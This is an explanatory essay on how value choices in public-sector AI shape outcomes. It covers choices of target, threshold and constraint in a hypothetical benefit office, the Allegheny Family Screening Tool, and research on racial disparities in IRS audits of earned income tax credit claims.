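# Rights, equity and efficiency in the objectives of public-sector AI

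## Where values enter a government AI system

Public-sector AI is software that government bodies use to predict, classify, decide or write. Tax authorities use it to choose returns for audit, and benefit agencies use it to look for mistaken or dishonest claims. Police forces use it to plan patrols, and housing and child welfare offices use it to sort the people who come to them. Agencies nearly always have more files than their staff can read, so the software affects whose cases officials look at first and whether they look at some cases at all.

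The objective of a government AI system is the quantity or goal that its designers want it to increase or reduce, such as money recovered or cases closed. It is part of the value specification, which is the full set of choices that determine what an AI system pursues and what it may not do. A few of these choices appear in law or in a minister's speech, but many more are made in a contract, a database query or a settings file by people who tend to regard them as technical.

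### Three kinds of system

How a value enters a system depends on how the system works. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government AI into five classes: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. A coarser division into rules, predictive models and language models is enough for tracing values.

Rule-based automation carries out instructions that people wrote in code, such as stopping a payment when income exceeds a limit. The values are in the rules, and anyone with access to the rules can read them. The effects of the rules are harder to foresee. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule does not mention sex, but it may exclude women who took maternity leave.

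A predictive model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases. Developers supply the records and choose the outcome to predict, and the fitting procedure, rather than a person, calculates how much weight to give each piece of information, such as a change of address. Values enter before fitting, in the choice of outcome and records, and after it, in the choice of the score at which the agency acts.

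Language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce text. A company trains a model on a very large body of writing, then trains it further to behave as the company wants. The agency that buys the model adds instructions in ordinary language. Both organisations have therefore put values into the model before the public uses it. Agentic systems can also take actions, such as opening files or sending letters, and the agency's instructions govern those actions as well as the text.

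### A thousand claims and fifty reviews

A hypothetical case shows the parts of a value specification in the order an agency chooses them. The agency pays a benefit to 1,000 households and has enough staff to review 50 claims this month.

Values first enter a government AI system when managers choose its task. They could ask for a system that finds wrong payments, households that never applied, or letters that people misunderstand. If they ask for a ranking of claims to review, all later decisions are made within that task, and tuning the system will not turn it into one that explains the rules better.

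The next place values enter is the target variable, the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict. A full check of all 1,000 claims would be too expensive, but here is what it would show.

| Claimants | Claims | Claims with an error | Total overpaid | Total underpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers with changing hours | 50 | 30 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Self-employed people | 50 | 10 | $30,000 | $0 |
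| Disabled people owed a supplement | 50 | 15 | $0 | $24,000 |
| Everyone else | 850 | 45 | $4,500 | $0 |

In this simplified example, the model distinguishes claims only by these groups. If the target is the likelihood of any error, all 50 of the month's places go to shift workers, because 60 per cent of their claims are wrong. Reviewers find 30 errors, most of them small. If the target is money overpaid, the places go to the self-employed, and reviewers find only 10 errors but recover $30,000. If the target is money underpaid, the places go to disabled claimants, and the agency pays out $24,000 that it owed them.

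The three lists come from the same claims, staff and software, but have no household in common. Each is the efficient list for a different result, if efficiency means getting more of a stated result for a given cost. Revenue services face the same choice when they decide what a tax audit should maximise.

An agency that adds up the money in both directions still has to decide how much a dollar in a claimant's hands is worth relative to a dollar in the treasury's. This is a welfare weight, which sets how much a gain to one person counts relative to an equal gain to another. If the weight is one, or is left out of the formula, which has the same effect, the self-employed come first. Disabled claimants come first once a dollar in their hands counts for more than $1.25 of the treasury's.

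The agency's files do not contain any of these targets in the form the managers had in mind. They contain past corrections, cases in which a reviewer looked at a claim and changed the payment. A past correction is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. The proxy fails where a reviewer made a mistake and also where no reviewer looked, though the second kind of failure is harder to notice.

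The data can make that gap much wider. Suppose staff have reviewed shift workers every year but have never reviewed disabled claimants, and only 3 of the 15 underpaid households noticed the problem and appealed. The records will then show an error rate of 6 per cent for disabled claimants, when the real rate is 30 per cent. A model trained on "any error" will rank them far below the self-employed, so reviewers will continue to skip them and next year's records will again understate their error rate.

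A score has no effect until somebody sets a threshold, the predicted probability or score above which the agency acts. Suppose the model again has the any-error target and good data. A threshold of 50 per cent flags the shift workers, 30 of whose claims are wrong and 20 right. The 20 wrongly flagged are false positives, and another 70 households whose errors are missed are false negatives. If the threshold is lowered to 15 per cent, the model flags 150 claims. It then finds 55 errors and misses 45, but 95 households with correct claims get a review they did not need. Which threshold is better depends on what a review does to people. The 95 unneeded reviews may be tolerable if each is a phone call, but if the agency suspends payment while it checks, those 95 households go without money.

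The reliability of a flag also depends on the base rate, the share of a group that has the predicted characteristic. Here, the base rate of wrong claims is 10 per cent across all 1,000 claims, 60 per cent among the shift workers and about 5 per cent among the 850 others. A better model could distinguish between claims within each group, catching 80 per cent of the wrong ones and flagging 10 per cent of the correct ones. Among the shift workers, it would flag 24 wrong claims and 2 correct ones. Among the 850, it would flag 36 wrong claims and about 80 correct ones. The model would be equally accurate for both groups by those two measures, but a flag would nearly always be justified for a shift worker and mistaken about seven times in ten for someone in the large group. An official who sees only the word "flagged" cannot tell which of these applies.

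The agency can also set constraints, which are conditions that a decision must meet even when breaking them would serve the objective better. For example, it might bar itself from stopping a payment before the claimant has had a chance to reply. Conditions like this usually protect a right, which is a claim that gains to others are not enough on their own to override. The agency might also rule that no group may fill more than 30 of the 50 places. Reviewers would then take 30 shift workers and 20 disabled claimants, and the agency could see the effect of the constraint, which is that they find 24 errors a month on average instead of 30.

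The number of cases that staff can review also limits every other choice, though it looks like a budget matter. With 100 wrong claims and only 50 reviews, the agency would miss half the errors even if its model were flawless. It cannot apply a threshold of 15 per cent unless it can review 150 claims. If it doubled its reviewers, the any-error target would select disabled claimants for review as the next-riskiest group, without any change to the model.

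In a language model, values enter largely through the written instructions. Suppose the agency adds an assistant that answers claimants' questions. One manager instructs it to settle each enquiry in as few messages as possible, while another instructs it to check, before closing an enquiry, whether the person may be entitled to more. A disabled claimant asks when her next payment is due. Under the first instruction she gets the date, and under the second she may also learn about a supplement she could claim. This difference doesn't appear in any target variable or threshold, so the agency can find it only by reading the instruction and testing the assistant on many enquiries. The testing is necessary because the same instruction can lead to different behaviour in different models.

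### How public administration has classed its values

Administrators argued over these matters long before they used AI models. Hood (1991), in *A Public Management for All Seasons?*, examined new public management, a reform movement of the late 1970s and 1980s whose followers wanted explicit targets, measured outputs and tight control of costs. They presented it as a neutral instrument that elected politicians could use to pursue any goal by changing the settings. Critics replied that it increased efficiency but reduced equity. Hood thought defenders could answer this too easily by saying that equity was one more goal the system could be set to pursue. In his view, a serious objection had to show that different ideas of good administration need different designs.

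He therefore divided administrative values into three families, sigma, theta and lambda. Under sigma values, good administration is lean and purposeful, and failure means waste. Under theta values, it is honest and fair, and failure means bias or abuse of office. Under lambda values, it is robust and resilient, and failure means breakdown. He argued that an organisation designed around thrift may be badly placed to deliver the other two. The thousand claims are a small example of this. Switching the target from overpayment to underpayment is a change of settings in the software, but the agency has hardly any records of underpayment because it never organised itself to look for them.

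Equity here means fairness in how benefits and burdens fall on people, including both equal treatment of groups and priority for those in need. The American scholar H. George Frederickson did much to establish it in the field. In *The State of Social Equity in American Public Administration* (2005), he recalls that for generations his discipline assumed that good administration was equally good for everyone. That assumption became hard to maintain in the 1960s, and social equity became a "third pillar" alongside economy and efficiency. Frederickson wants administrators to ask whether a programme is effective and then for whom it is effective. In the example, all three lists of 50 are effective, but they differ in whom they benefit.

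### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Pennsylvania law requires Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, to investigate every report of child abuse. For reports of neglect, which are the large majority, the county's call screeners decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a predictive model that uses a family's government records to produce a score from 1 to 20. Researchers have studied it more closely than almost any other system of its kind. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by Gerchick and colleagues for the American Civil Liberties Union, examines its design in detail. Most of the audit's figures describe the version in use in 2021. The county has since replaced that version, but several of its design choices carried over.

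The screening tool's task was to advise on which families to investigate. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) lists three aims: missing fewer dangerous situations, sending fewer investigators to low-risk families and making screeners use data more consistently. The county had reason to act, because before the tool, screeners sent investigators to almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. But prediction can also be used for purposes other than investigation. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares the tool with Hello Baby, another predictive model in the same county, which steers families towards early support. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, treat Allegheny as a case in which procurement and design ruled out community influence before any consultation began. The county lists community engagement among the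 steps it took. Both accounts could be true if residents were commenting on a tool whose task the tender had already fixed.

The model predicts whether a court will order a child removed from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, which is a fair reason, since anyone can call a hotline but removal needs a judge. Removal is still only a proxy for harm to children, which is what the county cares about. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts what the authorities will do. Where caseworkers and courts remove children too readily from some families, the model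 will rate those families as dangerous, and where they overlook harm, it will rate the children as safe. The ACLU team adds that the tool helps decide who gets investigated, and so affects the removals that developers later treat as the truth. The county's main protection against this is that investigators never see the score, so it can't sway them, but they still visit only the families that screeners send them to.

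Another complaint is about what the target leaves out. Studies reviewed in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) found that by predicting maltreatment risk, child welfare algorithms focus on a family's deficits and overlook its strengths.

The data came from nearly 77,000 referrals between 2010 and 2014, with about 800 variables on each. They included records of jail, juvenile probation, public benefits and publicly funded mental health care. Such a database includes a family that gets therapy through public insurance but not one that pays for a private therapist. Some of the variables record whether a person has *ever* been in a given system, which the person can never change. Race was not a predictor, but 27 per cent of referred households with a Black member had a juvenile probation record, compared with 9 per cent of other households.

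The developers judged the model by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. When the ACLU team retrained the model without the probation records, the AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of families with such records who were labelled high-risk fell by more than 10 per cent. The county could therefore have labelled a different set of families high-risk with practically the same accuracy, so choosing between the models was a policy decision.

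Choosing the threshold was another such decision. The scores, from 1 to 20, are ranks, each covering a twentieth of the children in the test data. Fewer than half of the children with the top score were later removed, so even at that score most flags were false positives by the tool's own target. Screeners saw only the highest score in the household, or a label derived from it. In the audit's example, a report concerns a child with a score of 5 whose siblings score 10 and 18, and the whole family counts as high risk because of the 18. With individual scores, Black and non-Black families were spread fairly evenly over most of the scale. Under the household label, 33 per cent of Black households were high risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households, and household size did not explain the difference.

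A report is labeled high-risk if it scores 18 or higher and there is a child under 16, which makes investigation the default. The low-risk label, which makes dismissal the default, once required a score below 11 and no child under 12. By 2024 it covered scores up to 12 and children as young as 7. A report could therefore be treated differently under the new thresholds even if nothing about the family had changed.

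Staff decide how to act on a family's score. Supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory investigations in the early period, according to research that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises. During the first year, a fault put wrong scores on some screens, but screeners' decisions followed the correct scores, which they could not see, more closely than the wrong ones. Hood would have classed this as resilience. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to show that they paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle. The finely graded scale may therefore work in practice as two signals, very high and very low, which would make the cut-offs matter more than the eighteen or so steps between them.

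The most recent evidence on results favours the tool. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared neglect referrals before and after August 2016. Before then, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving White children. The tool cut that gap by 3.3 points, and it cut the gap in removals within three months nearly in half, by about 1.7 points. False positive and false negative rates fell for both groups. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan led the tool's development, so the findings should be read with care, though a Stanford team also found that gaps narrowed. The county's summary of the Stanford work, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), lists only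 the narrower gap in cases opened for services as statistically significant.

These findings do not refute the audit, because Rittenhouse and colleagues compare screeners who have the tool with screeners who lack it, while the ACLU team compares the tool with other versions the county could have had. A tool can improve on unaided human judgement and still place more suspicion on some families than its accuracy requires. Rittenhouse and colleagues also define a false negative by a later removal, so their accuracy gains are gains in predicting removals, which may not track harm. A randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, found that access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries. However, few of the families there were Black, and that tool set no default decision.

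The legal position is less clear. Lawyers for parents object to the use of mental health records as risk factors. One of them told the ABA Journal that the US Justice Department had opened a disability discrimination inquiry in February 2023, but the department declined to comment (*Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*). Oregon gave up its screening tool in 2022, while Allegheny County has kept its own. In May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which oversees federal child welfare funding, offered $6 million for states, territories and tribes to pilot predictive models. ACF (2026) expects these models to keep low-risk families out of the system and speed up placements for children who need them. Each grantee will develop a model for its own data and needs, so it will have to choose its own target, records and cut-off.

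## What efficiency means and who bears its costs

Efficiency depends on the result an agency wants and on whose costs are counted. Economists and administrators use the word in at least four senses, and a system can be efficient in one sense but wasteful in another.

### Four meanings in one benefit office

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit each year and 8,000 of them are entitled to it. The office interviews each applicant for an hour. It is considering replacing the interviews with either a chatbot that screens applicants or a long online form that people complete without help. An hour of an applicant's time is worth $15.

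| Design | Agency cost per application | Entitled people paid | Agency cost per entitled person paid | Cost to each applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | $40 | 8,000 | $50 | $15 (1 hour) |
| Chatbot | $30 | 5,000 | $60 | $15 (1 hour) |
| Online form | $10 | 8,000 | $12.50 | $60 (4 hours) |

In its simplest sense, efficiency means a lower agency cost per case. By that standard the chatbot is more efficient than the interview, because it costs $30 per case and the interview costs $40. The chatbot also turns away 3,000 people who should have been paid, but this doesn't affect its cost per case, because a case closed wrongly counts the same as one closed correctly.

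For the thousand claims, efficiency means cost-effectiveness, or getting more of a stated result for each unit of money. If that result is an entitled person paid, the chatbot is worse than the interview, at $60 per person instead of $50. The online form looks clearly best, at $12.50.

Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses for everyone, including applicants, to find the option with the greatest total net benefit. Replacing the interview with the form saves the agency $300,000 a year but takes applicants extra time worth $450,000, a net loss of $150,000. The agency's own accounts show only the saving because the work has moved to applicants.

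If designers cut the form to two hours, applicants would lose $150,000 and the agency would still save $300,000. The form would then meet what economists call the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, because the agency could compensate the applicants and still gain $150,000. The criterion does not require the agency to pay that compensation.

The Pareto standard is stricter, because a Pareto improvement must make someone better off and no one worse off. A situation is Pareto efficient when no such improvement is left. Even the two-hour form leaves each applicant $15 worse off, so it is not a Pareto improvement unless the office pays them at least that much. The standard is little help in choosing whom to audit, since almost any new list makes someone worse off by adding them. A plan to audit only the poor could therefore be Pareto efficient.

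Governments can report savings without saying which of these they have achieved. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025. Its chief executive called the 2026 filing season the most successful in the agency's history, but Williamson and Chen (2026) argue in *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* that both service and enforcement have declined. Audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. A smaller payroll lowers costs, but whether it is more efficient in any other sense depends on what the missing staff would have produced.

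*IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) reports that incorrect answers from the agency's chat services could lead people to file incorrect tax returns. The IRS saves the cost of a conversation, but the taxpayer may have to deal with the error later.

Some critics think this is the usual pattern. Banerji and Satija (2025), in *AI as Double Speak for Austerity*, argue that governments present AI projects as efficiency measures while cutting housing, education and healthcare. They cite Amnesty International's research in Serbia, where an automated welfare system used erroneous data and cut poor people off from social assistance. Their article is an opinion piece without costings, so it cannot establish how common the pattern is. But the Serbian case resembles the chatbot in the table, because an agency that wrongly refuses someone closes the file and keeps the money.

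### Who gets audited, and for what

An unusually detailed study of what happens when an agency changes the result it pursues also concerns the IRS. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers. Much of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. The credit is refundable, so the government pays out any amount beyond the tax a person owes. The average credit for 2014, the study's main year, was $2,122, and a family with three or more children could get up to $6,143. A child counts only if they are related to the claimant and live with the claimant for more than half the year.

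The IRS usually audits EITC claimants by sending a letter that asks for documents. In 2014 it conducted 94 per cent of these audits by mail, and in two-thirds of all cases it withheld the refund until the audit ended. If the agency receives no reply by the deadline, it generally disallows the claim.

The researchers had about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 ordinary audits for 2014. Ordinary audits reveal nothing about the people the IRS didn't audit, so the researchers also used nearly 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 in which the IRS picked taxpayers at random and checked almost every line of their returns. The random audits show what errors exist across the population, and so what a different selection method would have found.

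The IRS does not record race. For each taxpayer, the team therefore estimated the probability of being Black, *b*, from first name, surname and neighbourhood:

*b* = P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(neighbourhood | Black) × P(Black) ÷ (the same product for Black people + the same product for non-Black people)

Here P(surname | Black) is the share of Black people who have that surname, and the other terms are read the same way. The formula treats the three clues as independent within each racial group, which is not quite true. The team checked the results against about 2.5 million matched North Carolina voter records, in which voters had reported their own race.

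Elzayn and colleagues then estimated the audit gap in two ways. One, the splitting method, counts a taxpayer with a *b* of 0.3 as 0.3 of a Black taxpayer and 0.7 of a non-Black one. The other fits a straight line to audit rates as *b* rises and takes the difference between the line's values at *b* = 0 and *b* = 1. In the North Carolina data, Black taxpayers faced more audits than others with the same *b*, so the splitting method understates the gap. Audits also rose with *b* among people of the same race, so the line overstates it. If *D* is the true gap, *Y* is whether the IRS audited someone and *B* is whether the person is Black, the splitting method gives *D* − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] / Var(*B*), and the line gives *D* + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] / Var(*b*). Both covariances, which measure how much two things rise together, were positive, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

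By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits claimants more than most people, but this explained only part of the gap. Among claimants, the IRS audited 3.00 per cent of Black taxpayers and 1.04 per cent of others, by the more cautious method. Among non-claimants, the gap was at most about 0.2 percentage points.

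Computers select most EITC returns for audit and do not use race, so the disparity is unlikely to come from officials treating identical returns differently. Differences in underreporting do not fully explain it either, because Black claimants were still audited at a higher rate than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

### Why the gap reversed

Government documents describe the main IRS programme for selecting EITC returns as a search for people who do not qualify for the credits they claim. The team simulated this with a model whose target variable was the dollar value of overclaimed refundable credits. A second model predicted total underreporting, meaning all the tax a person failed to report from any source, including business income. The team used each model to rank the randomly audited claimants, then simulated auditing the top 1.45 per cent, the real audit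 rate. They also ranked the same people by the true amounts, which no agency could do in advance, to separate the effect of the target from the effect of prediction errors.

| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited | Underreporting found per year | Cost to the IRS per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS practice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | not simulated | not simulated |
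| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.30 billion | $13 million |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.11 billion | $134 million |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $3.98 billion | $23 million |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.86 billion | $99 million |

When the model predicted credit overclaims, Black claimants were 2.6 times as likely as others to be selected for audit, close to what the IRS did in practice. When it predicted total underreporting, they were about a quarter as likely as others to be selected. Changing the prediction target reversed the gap, even though the claimants and the number of audits stayed the same.

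The reversal occurs because the two targets select returns with different kinds of mistakes. Someone who wrongly claims a child can lose a large credit, but no more than the maximum, while someone who hides business income can owe far more. Some high-income EITC claimants report so little of their income that they appear to qualify. Their overclaimed credit is only a small part of what they owe, so a model that targets only overclaimed credits ranks them too low. Among the returns with the most total underreporting, the average shortfall was $22,578, of which $3,909 was overclaimed credit. Among those with the largest credit overclaims, the average shortfall was $9,595, of which $8,191 was overclaimed credit.

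The rates of these mistakes differ by race. About 27 per cent of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent, compared with 16 per cent of others. But only 0.05 per cent of Black claimants were among the top 1 per cent of business income underreporters, compared with 0.21 per cent of others. The authors did not investigate why errors about children differ, but they suggest that part of the reason is the lower marriage rate among Black Americans, combined with rules that stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support the child.

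The target accounts for only part of the gap. Selecting by true credit overclaims would produce a gap of 1.08 percentage points, while selecting by predicted overclaims produces 1.75, and the real gap was 1.96. Uneven prediction errors probably explain part of the difference. For example, the IRS uses birth records to check claims for children, and those records more often lack the father's details when the claimant is Black. Better data could therefore narrow the gap even if the IRS kept its target.

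Elzayn and colleagues cite a precedent from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future health costs as a proxy for need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The designers of that software had chosen a poor measure of need. The IRS, by contrast, does want to find credit overclaims, so the audit gap comes more from a policy priority than from a bad proxy.

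### Which target is efficient?

The total-underreporting model found $1.81 billion more a year than the credit model. It also cost about ten times as much, because business income is harder to check and 93 per cent of the returns it selected had substantial business income, compared with 3 per cent under the credit model. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns.

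Which model is more efficient depends on what the agency means by efficiency. The credit model's audits find about $177 per dollar of examination cost and the other model's about $31, so an official who wants the most money per dollar would keep the credit target. An official who wants the most revenue after costs would switch, because the extra $121 million spent brings in about $15 per dollar. Elzayn and colleagues take the second view and conclude that reducing the racial gap need not conflict with detecting underreporting efficiently.

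Their conclusion assumes that the IRS can fund more expensive audits. At the average cost of the audits that the total-underreporting model selects, $13 million would pay for about 38,000, less than a tenth of the current number. To match the credit model's $2.3 billion, each would have to find about $61,000, but the returns this model selected understated tax by about $10,000 on average. The researchers acknowledge that the IRS might have to do fewer EITC audits in the short term. They also tested a compromise that selected returns for total underreporting but kept the share of business returns unchanged. Black claimants made up a larger share of those audited than without this restriction, but a smaller share than under the credit model or in actual audits.

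None of these sums includes the cost to the people audited. According to earlier research, the average mail audit takes the taxpayer an estimated 30 hours and costs them $643, including the value of their time. That is nearly 28 times the $23.09 that the IRS spends on a simple EITC audit. If EITC claimants are typical of people who receive mail audits, the 384,000 mail audits they faced in 2014 took about 11.5 million hours of their time. Like the benefit office's online form, but on a national scale, mail audits are cheap for the agency partly because the taxpayer does most of the work.

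Auditing more businesses would not necessarily reduce that burden. In-person audits cost the taxpayer more on average than mail audits, at $1,717 for what the IRS calls office audits and $4,431 for field audits. They take 38 and 34 hours respectively, not much longer than a mail audit, but the dollar figures include other expenses and value higher earners' time more. In a cost-benefit analysis that used these values, a low earner's lost day would count for less than a high earner's, even if the low earner found it harder to spare.

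The revenue figures do not measure net benefit either, because every dollar the IRS recovers is a dollar a taxpayer loses. Recovery can still benefit society, for instance by deterring evasion or letting the government tax honest people less, but a full analysis would have to estimate those effects separately.

The IRS's own measure of success can hide mistakes. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the "no-change rate", the share of audits that produce no extra revenue. The IRS tries to keep this rate low. If a person never replies, the IRS disallows the claim and counts the audit as a "change", so an audit can count as a success even if the letter went to an old address. IRS officials told the GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, and the IRS uses past results to plan future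 audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the tax audit study, found that designing algorithms to minimise the no-change rate tended to raise the audit rate for Black taxpayers.

The researchers also never observed race directly for most taxpayers, and confidentiality rules limited what they could examine and publish about the actual IRS models. Their figures are the adjustments that auditors recommended, before appeals and unpaid bills, so the treasury would collect less. They did not measure deterrence, and their cost estimates leave out stress, delayed refunds and credits that people fail to claim in later years. Results for other racial and ethnic groups might differ. The main gap is still hard to dismiss, because it also appeared in 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018 and remained when race was estimated in several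 other ways.

### What the IRS has changed since

The agency acknowledged the problem in 2023. In a letter that September, the IRS (2023) promised to substantially reduce the number of mail audits focused on the EITC and certain other refundable credits. It kept that promise in the first year. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, shows that new EITC audits in the division responsible for most of them fell by 53 per cent, from 183,607 to 86,521. Such a cut subjects fewer people to audits but does not by itself change the ratio between groups' audit rates. If the IRS halved both rates, Black claimants would still be nearly three times as likely as others to be audited.

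The selection method has changed too, though less clearly. In 2024 the IRS introduced a new scoring model that largely replaced the old one within the same database programme. It also developed two machine-learning pilots. One is designed to identify people who do not qualify for credits, as the old system was. The other selects EITC returns based on their business expenses, partly to test the study's finding. The agency expected preliminary results from the business pilot in June 2025. It has also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing parental records, although more records are still missing for Black and Hispanic fathers than for White fathers.

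These are real changes, but they fall short of a general switch to targeting total underreporting. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no goals for reducing the racial gap and had not decided how it would use the results of its monitoring. The IRS said that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit. This principle is reasonable, but it doesn't specify whether "noncompliance" means overclaimed credits or all unpaid tax, and the study shows that the choice has a large effect on the racial gap in audits. As of January 2025, the GAO still listed all six of its recommendations as open, including one to exclude people who never replied when calculating the no-change rate.

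Staff cuts have since made cheap audits more attractive. In January 2026 ten senators wrote to the acting IRS commissioner, Scott Bessent, who had suggested that AI could make up for the loss of auditors. They said that the IRS had lost 26 per cent of the specialists who audit large businesses and wealthy people (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They also cited IRS figures showing that 0.7 per cent of EITC returns were audited, compared with 0.6 per cent of returns from people earning $500,000 to $1 million. They asked what would stop the agency from turning to easier mail audits of poorer people, and what it had done about racial disparities in 2025. In September 2026 *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits still fell mainly on the highest and lowest earners, and that middle earners were the least likely to be audited.

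The IRS does have a reason to keep checking credits. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reports that the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9 per cent in 2024 to 26.5 per cent, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. An improper payment is not necessarily fraud, and many observers blame the EITC's high error rate on its complicated rules, but the sum is too large for a tax agency to ignore. The high audit rate for EITC claimants also has a political origin. In 1997, House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to preserve the credit's funding in exchange for tougher enforcement. Even so, Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress does not require the IRS to put credit overclaims ahead of other unpaid tax.

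### Should agencies leave redistribution to the tax system?

An economist could accept these figures and still think that audit selection is the wrong place to pursue fairness. The best-known case for this view is Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994), which argues that legal rules should be efficient and that governments should help poorer people through taxes and transfers. Kaplow and Shavell were writing about rules such as liability for accidents, but their reasoning can be extended to the rules that an agency builds into software.

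The benefit office example shows why the idea is appealing. Suppose the office keeps the interview to spare applicants the extra work of the two-hour form. It then spends $300,000 a year to save them $150,000 worth of time. If it instead adopted the form and sent each applicant $20, each would be $5 better off than with the interview, and taxpayers would still save $100,000.

Applied to a government system, the case needs six premises:

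1. The efficient design is the one with the greatest total net benefit, counting everyone's gains and losses.
2. Taxes and transfers can help the same people that a less efficient design would help.
3. Helping poorer people through the design discourages work as much as helping them through taxes, because either way they lose something when they earn more.
4. The less efficient design also wastes resources, which a cash transfer avoids.
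5. The government actually makes the transfer.
6. Money can make up for the harm.

Kaplow and Shavell's central result rests on the ideas in the second, third and fourth premises. If those premises hold, an efficient rule combined with a suitable change in taxes can make everyone better off than an inefficient rule that favours the poor. Applying the result to a real agency also requires the other three.

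Kaplow and Shavell's argument supports maximising total net benefit, which requires counting everyone's costs, and most measures of agency efficiency don't do that. The argument does not support minimising cost per case, or maximising the money recovered while ignoring the 30 hours that an audit takes from a taxpayer. An agency that cites Kaplow and Shavell to defend a cheap system would first have to show that the system is still cheap once the public's costs are included.

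The tax system also cannot always compensate the people who bear the cost. It can redistribute by income, but the audit gap is between people of different races, including people with similar incomes. A general transfer also cannot target the individuals who were audited. If the government paid all EITC claimants equal shares of the estimated cost of mail audits of EITC claimants, each would get about $9, while an audited claimant would have lost $643. The IRS could compensate people directly, for example by paying those whose returns proved correct, but that would be part of the audit system's design rather than a change in tax rates.

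The claim about work incentives is plausible when people know what they would lose by earning more. Someone who knows that a benefit ends at a certain income may decide against an extra shift, whether the benefit is cash or an easier application. Audit selection is different because the IRS keeps its methods secret, so few people could adjust their hours in response. Redistribution through audits might therefore discourage work less than an equivalent tax. But secrecy also makes audits a poor way to redistribute, because voters cannot evaluate a hidden policy.

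A fairer design wastes resources in some cases but not in others. It did not in the tax study, where the target that reduced audits of Black claimants also found more unpaid tax, as long as the IRS could pay for the extra work. The objection that fairness is wasteful is much stronger against a policy of ignoring overclaims because the claimants are poor. That policy would reward families who claimed too much and do nothing for equally poor families who filed correctly. A larger credit would help both groups, so Kaplow and Shavell's advice is sound in this case.

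The argument's weakest premise is that the government will compensate the losers. A policy passes a cost-benefit test if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do, and the agency that makes the saving usually has no power to pay compensation. The IRS can change its audit model, but only Congress can increase the EITC. In the tax study, the same group had the higher audit rate in all five years examined. This weakens a reply open to the argument's defenders, that compensation for each decision is unnecessary because the losses will fall on different people each time and nearly everyone will come out ahead in the long run.

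Even if a government paid compensation, it could not repair every loss. It could pay for 30 hours of work at an agreed rate and add interest to a delayed refund, but a payment a year later would not restore a home that a family lost while waiting. Some harms, such as a false accusation of fraud, are not mainly financial. The estimates in the tax study omit stress and delay, so an agency that relied on them alone would set compensation too low.

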